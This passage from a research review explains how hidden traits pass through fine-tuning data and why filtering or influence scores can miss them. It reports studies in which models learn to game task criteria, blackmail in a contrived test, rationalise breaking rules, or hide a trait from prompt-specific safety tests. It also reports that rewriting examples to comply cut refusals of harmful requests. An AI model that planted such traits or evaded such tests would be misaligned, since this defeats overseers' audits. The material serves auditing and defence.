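The effect also occurs without a teacher model and with harmful traits. In one experiment, the training examples showed a model gaming the criteria for a task under a system prompt that asked it to do so. Under that prompt, a student trained on these examples alone gave misaligned replies to 6.7% of unrelated questions, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. Adding ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt to the training data raised the student's rate under the first prompt to 15.7%. Its rate under the ordinary prompt stayed at about the untrained level, so a safety test that used only that prompt would have missed the change.

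#### A regression with two explanations

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to data while penalising large weights. In the teacher's lists, the task of continuing a list always occurs with the name Michael, so either feature could account for the trait. Because the task is the larger feature, a small weight on it is enough to fit the data, and the penalty favours that solution. Ordinary questions do not involve number lists, so the trait never shows in the answers. The clean lists have the same task without the trait, which rules out the task as the explanation and leaves the name.

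A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. The task feature has a size of 10, the name has a size of 1, and there is one example of each kind. The loss is half the squared error on each example plus 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights. The table gives the predicted strength of the trait, from 0 to 1, for a question that contains only the name.

| Training data | Predicted trait |
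|---|---|
| Marked example only (task and name, with the trait) | 0.01 |
| Clean example only (task, without the trait) | 0 |
| Both | 0.83 |

The separate effects add up to 0.01. The interaction term of Heo and colleagues would not capture the interaction, because this prediction is linear in the weights and so has no curvature. The interaction arises because the clean example changes what the model learns from the marked one.

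Curvature correction also matters here. The clean example has no name and the question has no list, so the dot product of their gradients is exactly zero, and a search by gradient cosine would score the clean example zero. The full influence formula, applied to the model trained on both examples, gives the clean example a positive score almost equal to the marked example's, because the inverse Hessian accounts for how often the two features occur together. An approximate curvature matrix for a language model might not preserve that information.

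Developers who audited a suspicious dataset by fine-tuning a model on it alone would have found little or nothing in these experiments. A safer test is to train on the complete mixture, then again without the suspicious part.

The evidence so far comes from two small language models and an image classifier, trained on data the researchers constructed for the purpose. The regression is a hypothesis and does not cover every result. For example, one of the models, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, learned the German trait from about 50,000 marked lists without any clean lists.

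### Traits that survive filtering

Redundancy also limits what a developer can achieve by deleting data. Filtering sometimes works, as in Goodfire's experiment on preference data. But Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update, reports that filtering examples out of fine-tuning data often works surprisingly badly.

The update examines three traits of Gemini models: expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells the model it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and blackmailing someone in a highly contrived test scenario. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 data. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers were the original ones in the Olmo data, which other models had written. Negative emotion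 depended more on the prompts than on which model wrote the answers.

The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. For date confusion they took the 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail the 540 for which either answer involved role-play. They made three changes:

- Using Gemini's answers for only these prompts, and the Olmo answers for the rest, was enough to produce the trait.
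- Using the Olmo answers for only these prompts, and Gemini's for the rest, removed it.
- Dropping these prompts and keeping Gemini's answers to the rest had almost no effect.

The third result shows the duplicated-page problem on a larger scale. Google DeepMind notes that attribution methods usually simulate removing a small amount of data. If any large enough part of the data can teach a trait, removing a few examples has no effect, so those examples should score close to zero. Yet replacing the answers to these same prompts was very effective. One plausible reason is that the replacement answers taught the model how to behave on prompts like those in the test, whereas when the prompts were dropped, the model still learned the traits from the other Gemini answers. The researchers call their results preliminary and do not know which properties of the remaining answers carry the traits.

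A filter that checks answers one by one can also find nothing to remove. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, koghuashvili (2026) fine-tuned student models on the answers of a teacher model that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes rationalised its choices. The students could learn to rationalise breaking a rule even when their training dilemmas allowed either option, so no answer in the data broke a rule.

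### Removing a trait by replacing documents

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) studies subtle signals spread across a dataset, using answers from a teacher with a planted preference, such as one for the United Kingdom. The available figures on removal come from *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (Barlark, 2026), a satirical digest written by a language model, so they are only a rough guide.

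According to Barlark, the experiment used 4,000 answers with the planted preference, each paired with a clean version, and Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) as both teacher and student. MAGIC, which traces effects back through the training run, and a language-model judge chose the most effective documents to remove. Replacing documents with their clean versions generally worked better than dropping them. Replacement also helped when the documents were chosen at random, so part of the benefit came from adding clean data.

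In one comparison, the researchers replaced 1% of the documents. The student had originally mentioned the preferred subject in 63% of its replies.

| How the documents were chosen | Mention rate after replacement |
|---|---|
| SwapMagic, the researchers' new method | 31% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| Language-model judge | 54% |
| Random choice | 61% |

If these figures are right, replacing about 40 well-chosen documents halved the effect, which would be very unlikely if all 4,000 contributed equally. A trait can therefore depend much more on some documents than on others, even if it is invisible in any single one. The comparison also favours methods that follow the training run over a judge that reads the text, although MAGIC needs far more computation.

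### When small effects do add up

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) found that the sum of many tiny scores predicted the result well. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) to continue lists with uniformly random numbers. No teacher model generated the numbers, so they contained no hidden message.

They first trained a student on all the numbers. They then used the gradient dot product to estimate how much each number in the replies pushed that student towards naming the elephant as its favourite animal, compared with 16 other animals. Finally, they restarted from the original model and trained it on the same lists, but excluded the numbers with the strongest anti-elephant scores from the loss. The table gives the share of answers that named the elephant, averaged over five seeds.

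| Share of numbers left out | Elephant answers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 22% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 27% | 80% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 90% | 83% |

Leaving out random numbers kept the rate between 18% and 21%, close to the untrained model's 17%. Leaving out the most pro-elephant 10% lowered it to 1%.

The middle of the ranking is stronger evidence than the extremes. The researchers divided the numbers into ten equal groups by score and left out one group at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% to 50% across the groups and, near the middle, passed the level for random choice. A few numbers with unusually large effects could not produce this pattern. The scores seem to have been roughly right throughout the ranking, even though each number had a negligible effect.

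This is consistent with the failures of filtering. Random numbers push a model in all directions, and their effects on its favourite animal mostly cancel out. Removing some of the examples that push one way leaves a net push the other way. In data from a teacher with a trait, most examples may push the same way, so the examples left after filtering can still teach the trait.

Leaving out numbers hardly increased polar bear answers, and rarely chosen animals such as the snake reached only 6% to 8%. The best numbers to leave out differed between models, and even between seeds and data orders for the same model, so the scores described one training run rather than a general property of the numbers. Scores from the original model, before it had trained on any lists, were much less useful. Leaving out 27% of the numbers based on those scores raised the elephant rate to less than 30%, compared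 with 80% using scores from the trained model.

### Editing an example instead of removing it

The experiments with replaced answers suggest that an example can be a good place to intervene even if deleting it does little. The influence formula allows for this. If s(z) is the influence score of the original example and s(z′) the score of an edited version, the predicted change in the target quantity is

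(1/n)·(s(z′) − s(z))

Deleting the example gives only the second part, −s(z)/n. This changes little if the model already fits the original answer, but an answer the model does not expect can have a large gradient.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* compared reweighting training examples with rewriting them, using four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. The behaviour studied was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. The researchers ranked the fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC and selected the top and bottom 2.5%. They then retrained the models after deleting these examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their answers, and kept the order of the data fixed.

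Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the examples' responses to decline made the models decline more often, and rewriting them to answer made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

They repeated the experiment on Olmo 2 (7 billion parameters) with refusals of harmful requests. The table shows safety scores on harmful requests from WildJailbreak. Higher scores are safer, and the score without any change was 0.792.

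| Change to the selected examples | Highest scores | Lowest scores | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Influence scores clearly helped in choosing which examples to rewrite as refusals. For rewriting in the unsafe direction, random examples worked almost as well as the highest-scoring ones and better than the lowest-scoring ones. On another test, HarmBench, however, the highest- and lowest-scoring examples both had a larger effect than random ones. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as refusals made the model safer, but it did worse on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, with its score falling from 0.516 to 0.252.

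The first two rows are evidence against treating influence scores as literal predictions of what reweighting would do. The rewriting results support a weaker claim, that the scores can help identify prompts where a different answer would matter. A developer who plans to edit data could score the edited answers directly. When the researchers did this, the scores of the rewritten refusals rose, and examples that had counted against the behaviour now counted in its favour.

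### Influence from an earlier stage of training

One score per example also leaves out when the model saw the example. A pretraining passage changed an earlier version of the model, and fine-tuning then changed the model that resulted.

The one-parameter model shows how this can go wrong. Pretraining it on the values 2 and 6 gives θ = 4. Fine-tuning it on the value 8, with a penalty of ½(θ − 4)² for moving away from the pretrained value, then gives θ = 6. In the final model, the loss on the value 6 has zero gradient, so that example's influence score is zero. But if pretraining had used only the value 2, it would have ended at θ = 2, and fine-tuning would have ended at θ = 5 instead of 6.

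The influence formula can cover both stages by applying the chain rule twice. Let a be the candidate's gradient at the pretrained checkpoint, q the query's gradient at the fine-tuned one, H₁ and H₂ the Hessians of the two training losses, and μ the strength of the penalty. The score is

μ·q·((H₂ + μI)⁻¹(H₁⁻¹a))

The inner part estimates how the passage moved the pretrained parameters. The outer part estimates how much of that movement remained after fine-tuning, which is less in directions where the fine-tuning loss curves steeply. In the example, the formula predicts that removing the 6 lowers the final θ by 0.5, but the true decrease is 1. The estimate is much better than zero, but it is too small because the 6 supplied half of the pretraining curvature.

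Fine-tuning seldom includes an explicit penalty of this kind. A short run with a low learning rate can also keep the parameters close to their starting point, so a researcher has to choose a value of μ that approximates this effect. The calculation requires the pretrained checkpoint and a curvature matrix for each stage as well.
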